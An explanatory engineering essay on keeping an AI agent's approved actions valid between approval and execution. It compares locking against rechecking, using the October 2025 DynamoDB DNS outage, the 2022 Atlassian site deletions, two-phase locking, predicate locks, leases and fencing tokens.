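# Locking approved conditions or rechecking them just before an automated action

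## The gap between approval and action, and two ways to deal with it

In many automated systems, a person or a program checks some facts and approves an action based on them, but the action runs seconds, hours or days later, when the facts may have changed. Engineers have two standard ways to keep such changes from making the approved action wrong. They can prevent the facts from changing until the action is over, or they can let the facts change and check them again at the moment of acting. Anyone who lets an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) act on approvals now faces the same choice.

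Suppose such an agent manages a company's storage and proposes to delete snapshot S, a frozen copy of a disk. At 14:00 a person opens a preview, which shows that no job refers to S, no legal hold (an order to keep data, usually because of a lawsuit) applies, and a newer backup exists. The person approves. At 14:10 a colleague starts a restore job that reads from S. The agent has other work in its queue and gets to the deletion at 14:40. Nobody has withdrawn the approval, so the agent deletes data that somebody is using.

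The three facts in the preview are the *approved conditions*, the facts that must hold for an approved action to still be justified. The *gap* is the time between reading those facts and the action taking effect. Here it is at least forty minutes, and it could be longer because it starts when the facts are read, before anyone clicks "approve". If the preview came from an inventory that a program collects once an hour, the facts may date from 13:05.

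Programmers call the resulting bug "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, defines it as checking a resource before using it, when the resource's state can change in between and invalidate the check.

Researchers studying AI agents have described the same bug under new names. *Mind the Gap* (2025) places it between an agent's successive actions, when the agent reads something in one step and acts in the next on the assumption that nothing has changed. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call it an "evaluation-execution gap" and note that changes in policy or authority, as well as in facts, can invalidate an approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between two questions, whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it and whether the approval is still valid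 when the system applies it, and finds that earlier work mostly addresses the first.

A test in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows how an approved action can pass every check the system makes and still do damage. One agent session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session got its own approval and wrote a newer version of the file. The first session's change was then approved. The dispatcher (the component that launches the agent's tool calls) rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions. It did not check the version of the file, so it overwrote the newer one. This was the only execution the system allowed, so the test shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

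### Two answers for snapshot S

A *lock* is a claim on a resource that makes others wait or fail when they try to change it. The approval tool would lock S before it builds the preview and hold the lock until the deletion is done. The colleague's restore job at 14:10 would then fail or wait in a queue. MITRE advises locking before the check, so that the resource used is the same as the resource checked. A lock taken at 14:01 may protect a preview that went stale thirty seconds earlier. The preview described more than S, and a lock on S won't stop a clean-up script from deleting the newer backup at 14:20, so somebody has to lock the backup as well. A storage lock also can't delay a court order.

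A *recheck* tests the approved conditions again just before the action takes effect. It leaves S open to everyone. At 14:40 the agent queries the storage system again, finds the restore job, cancels the deletion and goes back to the person who approved it.

A plain recheck still leaves a gap. If the answer comes back at 14:40:00 and the deletion happens at 14:40:02, a job can start in between. A gap of two seconds instead of forty minutes may be good enough for ordinary accidents, but it is less reassuring if someone is trying to exploit it. MITRE notes that shortening the gap may make an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". To remove the gap, the storage system has to do the test and the deletion as one *indivisible* (or "atomic") step, so that no other change can happen between them. The usual tool is a conditional write, a change that the target system applies only if a stated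 condition holds at that instant.

A *transaction* is a group of changes that a system applies all together or not at all. If the agent deletes S and removes S from the catalog in one transaction, a crash can't leave only one of the changes done. But the preview from 14:00 may still be out of date at 14:40. A transaction helps with stale facts only if the agent reads the facts inside it and the database protects those facts from conflicting changes.

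Locking and rechecking are both meant to ensure that the approved conditions hold when the deletion takes effect, but they burden different parties. A lock makes the colleague with the restore job wait, even when the deletion would have done no harm, and that colleague may never have heard of the agent. With a recheck, a failed condition wastes the agent's preparation, and the approver has to look at the same request twice.

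### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, a stale check emptied a DNS record at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and caused an outage across much of a region. DNS records translate names into the numeric addresses that computers connect to, and this one was for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave much more detail in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference later that year, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

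DynamoDB receives its traffic in each region through hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over the servers behind them. The right mix of load balancers changes constantly, so a program called the DNS Planner watches their health and capacity and periodically writes a new plan, which lists a set of load balancers and a weight for each. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies these plans by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor do the same work independently in three separate zones, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

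Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one previously applied. It then goes through DynamoDB's endpoints (the names customers use to reach the service) one at a time. Each endpoint has its own lock. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors can't because they have to work when DynamoDB is down. Each of their locks is a text record in Route 53 that contains the current holder's name and an expiry time. If an Enactor finds a lock taken, it waits and tries again.

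That night one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row. Howard said this was what the written summary meant by "unusually high delays"; the team had expected the three Enactors to fail about equally often. Each wait put that Enactor further behind while the Planner kept writing plans. In Howard's slides, which used made-up plan numbers, it still had plan 110 when another Enactor finished installing plan 145 and started its clean-up. The clean-up deletes plans much older than the one just installed, so that Route 53 doesn't fill up with unused records. At about that moment the delayed Enactor got its lock and, relying on a check that had passed long before, pointed DynamoDB's main regional name back at plan 110. The clean-up then deleted plan 110, which left the name with no addresses. Clients that looked it up got a successful but empty reply.

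The next plan should have repaired this almost at once, but no Enactor could install it. When an Enactor changes the name, it also writes a rollback record in the same transaction, pointing to the plan active until then. With no active plan to point to, the code failed and so did the transaction. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this failure is the real bug and the race merely exposed it, because by AWS's own account, deleting the active record by hand would have caused the same outage. That seems right about the length of the outage, since Howard said DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had kept running, but the stale check still caused the record to be emptied.

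Errors began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers had traced them to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records by hand by 2:25. Customers could connect again as cached replies expired, which took until around 2:40. The wider event lasted fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 the next afternoon. Part of the delay came from leases, which are locks that expire by themselves after a set time. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, holds a lease on each of its physical servers, and it could not renew them without DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many servers needed a new lease at once that the attempts timed out. Engineers had to throttle incoming work and restart machines, and restored the leases by 5:28 AM. A backlog of network updates and health checks that kept switching between passing and failing took up most of the remaining hours. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS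 outage?* lists effects outside AWS: Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had trouble, and British taxpayers could not reach their tax portal.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a test of the lease recovery that had collapsed, and throttling based on queue length. According to Howard, the team had a validated fix on October 22, deployed it to the first region on October 24, and had it in every region by October 28.

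To validate the fix, the team wrote a formal model, a mathematical description that a program uses to work out every possible order of the steps. The model found no fault in the original design, because small changes to the code had introduced the race later. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) infers that a model written at design time would have found nothing. Approving a check-then-act sequence as safe therefore covers only the code as it stood at the time.

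### What a lock or a recheck would have done there

Locking blocks every other plan while one is being applied. An Enactor would take a single lock over all the endpoints, then check the age of its plan, and release the lock only after the last write and the clean-up. The check could not go stale while the Enactor held the lock. AWS did have locks, but each covered one endpoint, and the Enactor took them after its check. They kept two Enactors from writing to the same name at once but did not stop either from writing an old plan. Howard said the team knew of ways to extend a lock across endpoints but chose not to because the system was already complex enough.

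Two outside engineers modeled the race from the public account, and neither model shows it when the Enactor's critical steps run as one indivisible step. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, ran one planner and two enactors and had the checker search for an order of events that broke the rule that DNS must not go empty after an older plan has replaced a newer one. The checker found one, and running the problematic statements as one step fixed it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) started from a translation of that model in which the enactor's work was a single step. That version had no race, but one appeared when the work was split into receiving, applying and cleaning up. This is weaker than two independent confirmations, since one model descends from the other and neither engineer had AWS's code, but the models do show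 that the sequence AWS described publicly is enough to produce the failure. The second post also suggests that AWS split the steps for speed, but Howard says the team doesn't much care about the Enactors' throughput and wanted a system that was simple to reason about.

A lock across all endpoints would have had its own drawback, because a slow holder would have delayed every DNS change for DynamoDB in the region, including urgent ones such as moving traffic out of a partly failing zone.

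The recheck version would block an older plan when an Enactor tries to apply it. Route 53 already offers the means, because the locking scheme relies on it. Each batch of changes begins by deleting the lock record exactly as the Enactor last saw it, and Route 53 rejects the whole batch if the record has changed. A record holding the current plan number could be used the same way. At each endpoint, the Enactor would read the number, give up if it was higher than its own, and otherwise send a batch that fails if the number has changed since. The delayed Enactor would have found 145, dropped plan 110 and fetched the latest plan, and nothing else would have had to wait for it. The drawback is that this would also block deliberate rollbacks, so operators would have to reissue the old plan under a new number. AWS's summary promises a fix without describing it, so it is unclear whether the company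 did anything like this.

The clean-up also had a gap, nearly the same as the one in the case of snapshot S. Deleting a plan is safe only if no name points to it, but the clean-up checked the plan's age instead, which had always been a good enough substitute. If the deletion had failed whenever a name still pointed to the plan, DynamoDB would have run on an outdated but probably usable list of load balancers until an Enactor installed the next plan. Some old records would also have stayed in Route 53 until a later clean-up.

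## Listing the conditions an approval rests on and how fast they change

Locking approved conditions and rechecking them both require knowing what those conditions are, so both methods start from the same list. The AWS clean-up tested a plan's age, which was the wrong test, so repeating it a second before the deletion would have given the same wrong answer.

### The list for snapshot S

The list records each fact the approver relied on, which system holds it, who can change it, how often it changes, and whether the system that carries out the action can read it at that moment. The list is easiest to make while writing the program that builds the preview, since that program has to query each of those systems anyway. The list for snapshot S might look like this, with invented rates that count only changes that would make the fact false.

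| Fact the approver relied on | Held in | Who can change it | Invalidating changes per hour (assumed) | Can the storage system read it while deleting S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job reads from S | Job scheduler | Any colleague or agent allowed to start a restore | 0.09 | Only if jobs register with the storage system |
| A newer backup of the same disk exists | Backup catalog | Clean-up scripts, backup administrators | 0.008 | Only if the backup is in the same system |
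| No legal hold covers S | Legal department's register | Lawyers, sometimes on a court's order | 0.001 | No, unless someone copies each hold onto S as a flag |
| The approver may authorize this deletion, and the retention policy allows it | Permission system, policy files | Administrators, managers | 0.001 | Rarely |

The last column matters most for the design because a conditional write can test only facts that the storage system can read. Locking any other fact requires cooperation from the system that holds it. The column on who can change the fact shows who would have to wait for that lock.

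The condition "no job reads from S" covers all jobs, including those that don't exist yet at 14:00. If the agent rechecks only the jobs it saw in the preview at 14:40, it will find them unchanged but miss the restore job from 14:10. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that handles this problem. If a plan required every package in Pittsburgh to be on a truck, the planner watched the set of packages in Pittsburgh and reacted when a new one arrived. For S, the condition should be a query that runs afresh at each check, such as "the number of jobs reading from S is zero".

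The preview from 14:00 didn't show the fact in the last row, because previews rarely include permissions. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a preprint on reusing earlier analyses of an agent's actions, gives an example of why permissions belong on the list. An agent prepares a $73 refund when company policy allows up to $80, and the limit then drops to $40. The refund would still do exactly what the earlier analysis predicted, but it is no longer authorized.

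*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) adds still more conditions to the list. It proposes a central service that compares each agent's proposal with the current state before anything happens. That state includes policies, permissions, and the versions of the model, prompts, tools and verifiers (programs that check the agent's work) behind the proposal. The model's version belongs on the list only if the approver relied on the model's judgment. If someone approved "delete whatever the agent judges to be unused", the version matters because a new model might judge differently. It doesn't matter if they looked at the facts about S and agreed to delete it.

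### How likely a change is during the gap

Suppose that changes happen at an average rate r and independently of each other. Cut the gap T into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rT) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one change during the gap is therefore

1 − e^(−rT).

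The rates of invalidating changes in the table add up to 0.1 an hour. Suppose people and programs also make 3 harmless edits an hour to the same records, such as adding tags or updating a scan time. The gap for S is 40 minutes, or two thirds of an hour. The chance of any change in that time is 1 − e^(−3.1 × 2/3), about 87%, and the chance of a change that matters is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 2/3), about 6.5%. A system that canceled the deletion after any change would cancel it about 87 times in 100, and about 81 of those cancellations would follow only harmless edits.

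The chance of an invalidating change depends heavily on the gap T. If the preview came from an inventory collected at 13:05, T is 95 minutes and the chance rises to 15%. It is 91% for a gap of a whole day, and about 1 in 18,000 for the two-second gap that a plain recheck leaves.

Because the rates add up, the table also shows where protection would reduce the total most. Restore jobs account for nine tenths of it. If the designer protects against only those, the remaining chance of a change over 40 minutes is about 0.7%. These rates don't measure harm, and deleting data under a legal hold may be much worse than breaking a restore job.

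The independence assumption is often wrong. A failing disk may cause five restore jobs in ten minutes after a week without any. For the same average rate, clustered changes leave more gaps untouched than the formula predicts but make busy periods much riskier. Clusters may also coincide with approvals. An agent may propose deleting snapshots because storage is filling up, while colleagues are working on the same problem.

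The formula also does not account for changes that reverse themselves. A job that starts at 14:10 and finishes at 14:30 makes the condition false and then true again. If every invalidating change were a restore job lasting half an hour on average, the chance that one is running at 14:40 would be about 3.6%, compared with the 6.5% chance that one started at some point.

Logs can show how often a condition changes, but a log may contain no changes. At rate r per hour, the chance of seeing no changes in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if no legal hold has appeared in 3,000 hours of records, a cautious estimate of the rate is 0.001 per hour rather than zero.

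### A changed record and a changed justification

The 87% and the 6.5% correspond to a distinction in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Huawei. For example, an agent reads that a customer received a defective product, that nobody has refunded it, that it cost 80 pounds, and that the agent may refund up to 100 pounds. It proposes an 80-pound refund and waits for approval. While it waits, the limit changes. If the new limit is 90 pounds, the refund is still allowed, and if it is 50, it isn't. In both cases, the database reports only that the record has a new version.

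Lyu and colleagues call any change to a resource since it was read a *version conflict*. It is also a *decision conflict* if it makes a condition behind the pending action false or impossible to verify. A *version check* is a recheck that fails after any change to the resource, so it can't tell which version conflicts are also decision conflicts. Finding those requires a *condition check*, which fails only if a fact the approval rests on has become false.

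The paper's prototype, ATR, responds to a change in one of four ways:

- *Keep*: the limit falls to 90, every condition still holds, and the refund goes ahead.
- *Refresh*: the customer's display name changes. No condition depends on it, so ATR updates the name and keeps the refund.
- *Replan*: someone corrects the record to say that the product wasn't defective. This refund has lost its justification, but the agent may find another way to help the customer.
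- *Block*: the limit falls to 50, or another worker has already paid the refund. ATR doesn't release the action.

If several apply, the strictest one takes precedence. The choice between replan and block is partly up to the developer. A limit of 50 could instead make the agent replan by proposing a smaller refund or asking a manager, but ATR treats conditions about authority as reasons to block. For S, a new tag would mean keep, a running restore job would probably mean replan, and a legal hold would mean block.

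ATR stores each fact the agent read, with its version, and links those facts to the decision they support and the decision to the pending action. It also keeps an index from each fact to the actions that depend on it. When a notice of a change arrives, ATR looks up the changed field, follows the links, and tests only the conditions it reaches. Because notices can get lost, ATR also rereads all the required facts just before the action, compares their versions, and tests the conditions whose facts have changed. It then passes the versions it tested to the target system, which refuses the action if they have changed since.

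The paper argues that an action with a false blocking condition cannot get through, but this rests on five assumptions:

1. Every fact that can affect the action has a recorded link to it.
2. Each test is correct for its condition.
3. Any change that could make a condition false also changes the version of the record.
4. The versions sent to the target belong to the same readings that ATR tested.
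5. The target applies the action only while all those versions still match.

The third assumption could easily be false for S. Starting a restore job may add a row to the scheduler without changing the record of S. A version check on S would then pass while a job was reading the data, and it would fail whenever somebody added a tag.

The fifth is a problem for facts in other systems, such as the legal department's register. The paper tested this by changing the refund policy right after ATR had checked it. When the target compared only the order's version, all 100 refunds went through under a policy that no longer allowed them. When it also compared the policy's version, it rejected all 100. Because the researchers staged this sequence, the test shows how the failure works but not how often it happens.

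The main experiment had 210,000 runs, and ATR gave the expected answer in every one. The runs were 14,000 repeats each of 15 cases, combining three scenarios (refunds, cloud service repairs and purchasing) with five changes each. The runs used no language model, and the developers wrote the conditions, tests and expected answers, so the perfect score shows that the code follows its rules. Releasing every action without a check let through 126,000 invalid ones, or 60% of the total, because three of the five changes in each scenario were designed to make the action invalid. Replanning after every version change let no invalid actions through but discarded all 84,000 valid ones.

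In a smaller experiment, more useful for listing conditions, researchers randomly removed the only link to the decisive condition in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases. ATR then wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases. Nearly every missing link led to a wrong approval that no later step caught.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

On April 5, 2022, a script at Atlassian, the company behind the Jira project-tracking software, deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. Some customers had no access for up to 14 days. The script was supposed to remove one outdated app from each site. According to Atlassian's review (2022), the team requesting the deletion gave the team running the script the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to.

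Before the script ran, Atlassian's reviewers checked which interface it called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. A test in a staging environment couldn't find the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first run on 30 real sites worked, but the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct, so its success wasn't evidence that the list for the next run was correct.

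The condition "every identifier on this list belongs to the app" was already false at approval, because the team had supplied the wrong list. A lock would not have corrected it, and a recheck of the conditions that the reviewers had considered would have passed. If someone had written this condition down, a program could have tested it before the first deletion. This suggests adding a row for S, stating that the identifier in the request belongs to the snapshot and not to its source disk.

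Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a method for finding such assumptions that began in military planning. It looks for assumptions that are *load-bearing*, meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them, and *vulnerable*, meaning events could plausibly overturn them. Most plans contain dozens or hundreds of assumptions, few of them stated, and most are either unimportant or safe. Dewar recommends showing the list to someone who wasn't involved and telling them these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because that invites the newcomer to add one that seems obvious. He reports that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions that matter. That report comes from the method's own developer, who admits it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

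For S, an outsider might ask whether anyone has ever restored data from the newer backup. The preview showed that the backup exists, and the approver probably assumed that it works. An outsider might also ask why S is being deleted. If the approver agreed only because storage was nearly full, and a colleague adds disks at 14:20, every row in the table still holds but there is no longer any reason to delete S. The planner built by Veloso and colleagues also monitored the facts that had made it prefer one plan over another.

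No method finds every condition an approval rests on. Salas concedes that the proposed central service can compare only the dependencies it knows about, so if one is missing, an outdated proposal may look current. Dewar likewise says planners can't identify every way a plan could fail.

### Why a log of everything the agent read doesn't solve this

Software can automatically record every file and database entry that an agent reads, but that record is too long to serve as the list of conditions. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordinating several agents that work on the same data, explains that agents search whole code repositories and list every resource in a system, and that most changes to what they have read don't affect their plans. By the formula above, if an agent has read 200 records that each change once every 20 hours on average, the chance that at least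 one changes within 40 minutes is 99.9%.

The record of what an agent read can also omit conditions the approval rests on. *ContextBench* (2026) compared the lines of code that experienced developers marked as necessary for solving programming tasks with the lines that five coding agents running on GPT-5 read. Depending on the agent, only 20% to 32% of the lines it read were necessary, and it read only 46% to 61% of the necessary lines. Newer models may do better, and the lines needed to fix a bug aren't the same as the conditions behind an approval. Still, there is no reason to expect what an agent read to match the approver's reasons, especially since the approver may know something from a phone call that isn't recorded in any system.

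Even when the agent has read the right file, checking the whole file for changes may be too coarse. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), another test of how coding agents find relevant code, the passage that mattered typically took up 27 lines, or 4.7% of its file. If edits were spread evenly over a file, about 95 in 100 would miss the passage, but every edit would make a version check on the file fail.

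A full record is useful as a fallback. When ATR can't tell which facts a decision depended on, it can link the decision to everything the agent was given, so that a change in any of it triggers at least a replan. This protects against missing links but causes many false alarms, and it doesn't protect against a condition that nobody identified.

### Writing a condition so that a program can test it

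Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description, first showing a plan of the changes and then applying them. It has a simple format for listing conditions. HashiCorp's *Custom Conditions* explains that users can put a "precondition" next to the resource that relies on it, with an expression that must be true and a message to show if it isn't. One example requires a server's disk image to be built for the right type of processor. If a precondition fails while Terraform is applying the plan, Terraform doesn't make the planned changes to that resource.

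Terraform evaluates each condition as early as it can, so if the values are already known, it tests the condition during planning, before the gap instead of at the end of it. Terraform also has a separate kind of test, the "check" block, which only produces a warning. A listed condition can therefore be executable and still fail to stop an outdated action.

An agent's written reasoning can't replace such an expression. Suppose the agent wrote at 14:00, "S appears to be unused and we have good backups." The sentence reads the same at 14:40, whatever has happened to S, and a program can't check it because it doesn't specify which jobs count as use or which backup is good. ATR keeps free-form reasoning for audits but never uses it to authorize an action, and it treats a condition proposed by a model as untrusted until someone has turned it into a test. Nobody measured how well a model could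 extract the right conditions from ordinary text, so that step still needs a person.

CoAgent relies more on the model. It notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes, and the model judges whether the change affects its plan. This helps with conditions that nobody has expressed as a formula, but CoAgent's guarantee of correct results assumes that the model judges correctly. For an irreversible deletion, it would be safer to let the model stop the action or send it back to the approver, and to let only the written tests clear it to go ahead.

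## Holding the conditions fixed with a lock

A lock protects an approval only if the agent takes it early enough and keeps it long enough. For snapshot S, the procedure would look like this:

1. Choose what to lock, working from the list of approved conditions.
2. Take the locks, say at 13:59.
3. Read the facts and build the preview at 14:00.
4. Send the preview to the approver and keep the locks during the wait.
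5. Delete S at 14:40.
6. Release the locks once the storage system has confirmed the deletion.

An agent can easily make the mistake of reading the facts before it takes the lock, as AWS's Enactors did with a plan's age. It can also easily release the lock too soon. If it releases it right after sending the delete request, a restore job can start while the request is still in a queue.

A single lock on the whole storage account would cover both S and the newer backup, but it would also block everyone else's unrelated work. Separate locks would let that work continue, but the designer has to find everything that needs one. *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (Gray, Lorie and colleagues, 1976) describes this trade-off and a protocol that lets some tasks lock large units while others lock small ones inside them.

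### Shared and exclusive locks

Only one holder at a time can have an *exclusive* lock on a resource. Any number of holders can have a *shared* lock on the same resource, and while they do, nobody can get an exclusive one. Programs take a shared lock to read a resource and an exclusive lock to change or delete it.

The agent needs an exclusive lock on S by the time it deletes S. A shared lock is enough for the newer backup, since the agent only needs that backup to still exist. Colleagues can still restore from it, but the clean-up script has to wait.

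The agent could also hold a shared lock on S during the approval and exchange it for an exclusive one at 14:40. If every restore job takes a shared lock on S while it runs, the colleague's job can start at 14:10, and the deletion waits until that job finishes. With an exclusive lock from the start, the colleague's job waits until 14:41, by which time S no longer exists. Both versions keep the agent from deleting data that a job is reading, but only the shared lock lets the colleague restore from S.

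### Why two-phase locking works

Taking a lock before each change isn't enough to keep several tasks from spoiling each other's work. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, show this with two records, A and B, that must always be equal. Task 1 adds 100 to each, and task 2 doubles each. Suppose both records start at 100. If the tasks run one after the other, the records end at 400 and 400 or at 300 and 300, depending on which task goes first. Now let them overlap:

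- Task 1 locks A, raises it to 200 and releases it.
- Task 2 locks A and B, doubles them to 400 and 200, and releases both.
- Task 1 locks B and raises it to 300.

Each task held a lock on every record it changed, but A is now 400 and B is 300 because task 1 released A before locking B.

*Two-phase locking* forbids this. A task may not request a new lock once it has released one, so it has a growing phase, in which it collects locks, and a shrinking phase, in which it gives them up. (Two-phase commit, despite the similar name, is a different protocol, for getting several systems to carry out a change together.)

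We can prove that this works by numbering all the tasks' steps in the order they happen and noting the number of each task's first release. Suppose two tasks use the same record, at least one of them changes it, and task 1 uses it first. Task 1 must release the record before task 2 can lock it, so task 1's first release comes before task 2 takes that lock. Task 2 can't release anything until it has taken all its locks, so its first release comes later. So whenever two tasks conflict, the one that went first has the lower number. Running the tasks one at a time in the order of these numbers would give each of them the same inputs and produce the same result. The overlapping run above has no such order, because task 2 got A from task 1 and task 1 got B from task 2.

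If everyone follows the rule, the outcome is therefore the same as if the agent had read the facts, got its approval and deleted S with nobody else acting in between. The rule doesn't determine who goes first. In an airline example from the same paper, no seat is sold twice, but which passenger gets which seat can differ from run to run.

The guarantee also depends on the other tasks following the rule. Eswaran and colleagues prove that for any task that breaks the rule, there is a rule-abiding task that can produce a wrong result when the two overlap. A designer who doesn't know what else will run has to make every task follow the rule, including old clean-up scripts.

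### Deadlock between two agents

Suppose agent 1 proposes deleting S because a newer backup, N, exists. Agent 2 is trimming old backups and proposes deleting N because S exists. Without locks, each preview would show that another copy would remain, two people could approve the deletions, and both copies would be gone.

With locks, agent 1 takes an exclusive lock on S and asks for a shared lock on N. Agent 2 has already taken an exclusive lock on N and asks for a shared lock on S. Neither agent can continue because each is waiting for the other, which is called a *deadlock*. The deadlock prevents the loss of both copies, but S and N stay locked until something breaks it.

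A lock manager can break a deadlock by looking for tasks that are waiting for each other in a circle and taking the locks away from one of them. That task has to undo its changes and start again. Here neither agent has deleted anything, so there is nothing to undo, but an agent that loses a lock after its approval needs a new preview and perhaps a new approval.

Tasks can also prevent deadlocks by all taking their locks in the same order, such as alphabetically. Agent 1 would lock N first and then S, and agent 2 would wait for N without holding anything. When agent 2 got its locks, it would read the facts, find S gone and keep N. But each task must know at the start which locks it will need, and Eswaran and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to tell in advance exactly which data a task will use. This is even harder for agents that decide what to do as they go.

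Exchanging a shared lock for an exclusive one can also cause a deadlock. If two agents hold shared locks on S and both want to delete it, each waits for the other to release its lock. The usual remedy is a third kind of lock for an agent that intends to write. Only one agent can hold it at a time, but others can still read.

### Jobs that don't exist yet

Like a version check, a lock on the record of S can miss a new restore job, because the job may only add a row to the scheduler's table. The colleague could then still add job 812, which reads from S, at 14:10. Locking every row in the scheduler's table wouldn't help either, because the row for job 812 didn't exist when the agent took its locks.

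Database researchers call such a row a *phantom*. In an example from Eswaran and colleagues, one task locks all the bank accounts in the town of Napa and adds up their balances to compare with a separately stored total. Before it makes the comparison, another task opens a new Napa account and raises the total. The first task then finds a mismatch, although it had locked every Napa account that existed when it took its locks.

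Their solution is to lock a condition instead of a list of rows. A *predicate lock* on "jobs whose source is S" covers every row that fits this description, including rows that don't exist yet. The database records these locks and checks each new request against them. Two locks conflict if they apply to the same table, at least one is a write lock, and some possible row would fit both descriptions. The agent's read lock on "source is S" would therefore stop the colleague from adding job 812, but not from adding a job that reads from another snapshot.

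No program can decide for every pair of conditions whether they overlap. The paper therefore limits conditions to comparisons of a field with a fixed value, joined by "and", "or" and "not", because overlap between these is easy to test. If a condition doesn't fit this form, the task can lock a wider one that does, such as all restore jobs. Locks on even simple conditions can block harmless work, because the test considers rows that could exist. A lock on "source is S" conflicts with a request to edit all jobs with a priority above 5, even if no current job fits both.

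If the scheduler has no predicate locks, the designer can require it to take a shared lock on S before it accepts any job that reads from S. Locking that single record then holds the condition about jobs fixed. A script that adds rows directly to the scheduler's table would bypass the lock. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, a vendor's account of its own lock, makes the general point that every component has to take part in the locking protocol.

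### Leases, and holders that stall

If the agent crashes at 14:05 while holding an exclusive lock, nobody can use S until someone removes the lock by hand. A lease solves this by expiring. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea in *Leases* for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a workstation has a lease on a file, anyone who wants to change the file needs its permission or has to wait until the lease runs out. If the workstation crashes, the others have to wait, but nobody relies on a wrong copy.

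The scheme assumes that the machines' clocks roughly agree. According to a reader's notes, *Leases* finds terms of about 10 seconds efficient. At that length, an agent waiting 40 minutes for approval would have to renew its lease at least 240 times.

In that design the server that grants the leases also stores the files. Today the lock often comes from a separate service, and the storage system knows nothing about it. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains what goes wrong. For S it could happen like this:

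- At 14:39:50 the agent's program renews its lease for 30 seconds.
- At 14:40:05 it checks the lease, finds 15 seconds left and prepares to delete S. Then the program freezes.
- At 14:40:20 the lease expires, and ten seconds later a restore job gets the lock and starts reading S.
- At 14:41:05 the program resumes where it stopped and sends the delete request.

Checking the lease again before the deletion doesn't fix this, because the program can freeze between the check and the request. Kleppmann notes that some language runtimes halt a program to reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes, and that a program may also have to wait for a slow disk or a busy processor. The request can be delayed too. In one incident at GitHub, the network held up data for about 90 seconds. HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug.

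### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is the *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lock. The holder sends it with every request, and the resource refuses any request whose number is lower than one it has already seen. With the numbers from his example:

1. The agent gets the lock on S with token 33.
2. The agent's program freezes, and its lease expires.
3. The restore job gets the lock with token 34.
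4. The restore job sends 34 with its first read, and the storage system records 34 as the highest token for S.
5. The agent's program wakes up and sends the deletion with token 33. The storage system compares 33 with 34 and refuses.

In Kleppmann's version, the new holder writes to the file, and the storage system records token 34 with that write. A restore job only reads, so if the storage system recorded tokens only for writes, it would have no record of 34 and would delete S while the job was reading it. The same thing can happen when the new holder has read the data but not yet written anything. A new holder therefore has to present its token to the resource before it relies on anything it reads there.

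Kleppmann was arguing against Redlock, an algorithm that uses several servers, typically five, running the Redis data store and grants a lease when a majority of them agree. He objected that Redlock doesn't produce a number that rises with each lease and that it depends on clocks. If one server's clock jumps forward, the lease expires there early, and a second client can collect a majority while the first still treats its lease as valid.

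Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016), who wrote Redis and Redlock, replied the next day. He agreed that Redis should use a clock that can't jump. He pointed out that after a Redlock client has collected its majority, it checks how much time has passed, so a delay before that check only makes it discard the lock. A freeze after the check is still dangerous, but he argued that this is true of every lock that expires.

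He also criticized the tokens, asking why anyone needs a strong lock if the resource can refuse late requests. People often use locks because the resource can't check anything, for example when a program moves physical objects or calls another company's service. Where the resource can check, a random token is enough. The holder writes its token into the resource before starting work, and the resource applies the final change only if that token is still there.

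Kleppmann added a note saying that he stood by his conclusions, though Sanfilippo's reply made some good points. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on Sanfilippo's site, the two do agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees when the resource supports them.

Kleppmann is right that a lease can't stop a late deletion of S on its own. Sanfilippo's scheme has the advantage that it would detect even a restore job that only reads S, because each new holder marks the resource before doing anything else. His question about strong locks also matters for the design, because a storage system that can compare tokens when it deletes S is already rechecking something at the moment of action. It checks whether anyone else has held the lock since, which is a sound substitute for checking whether the facts have changed if everyone who could change them has to take the lock first.

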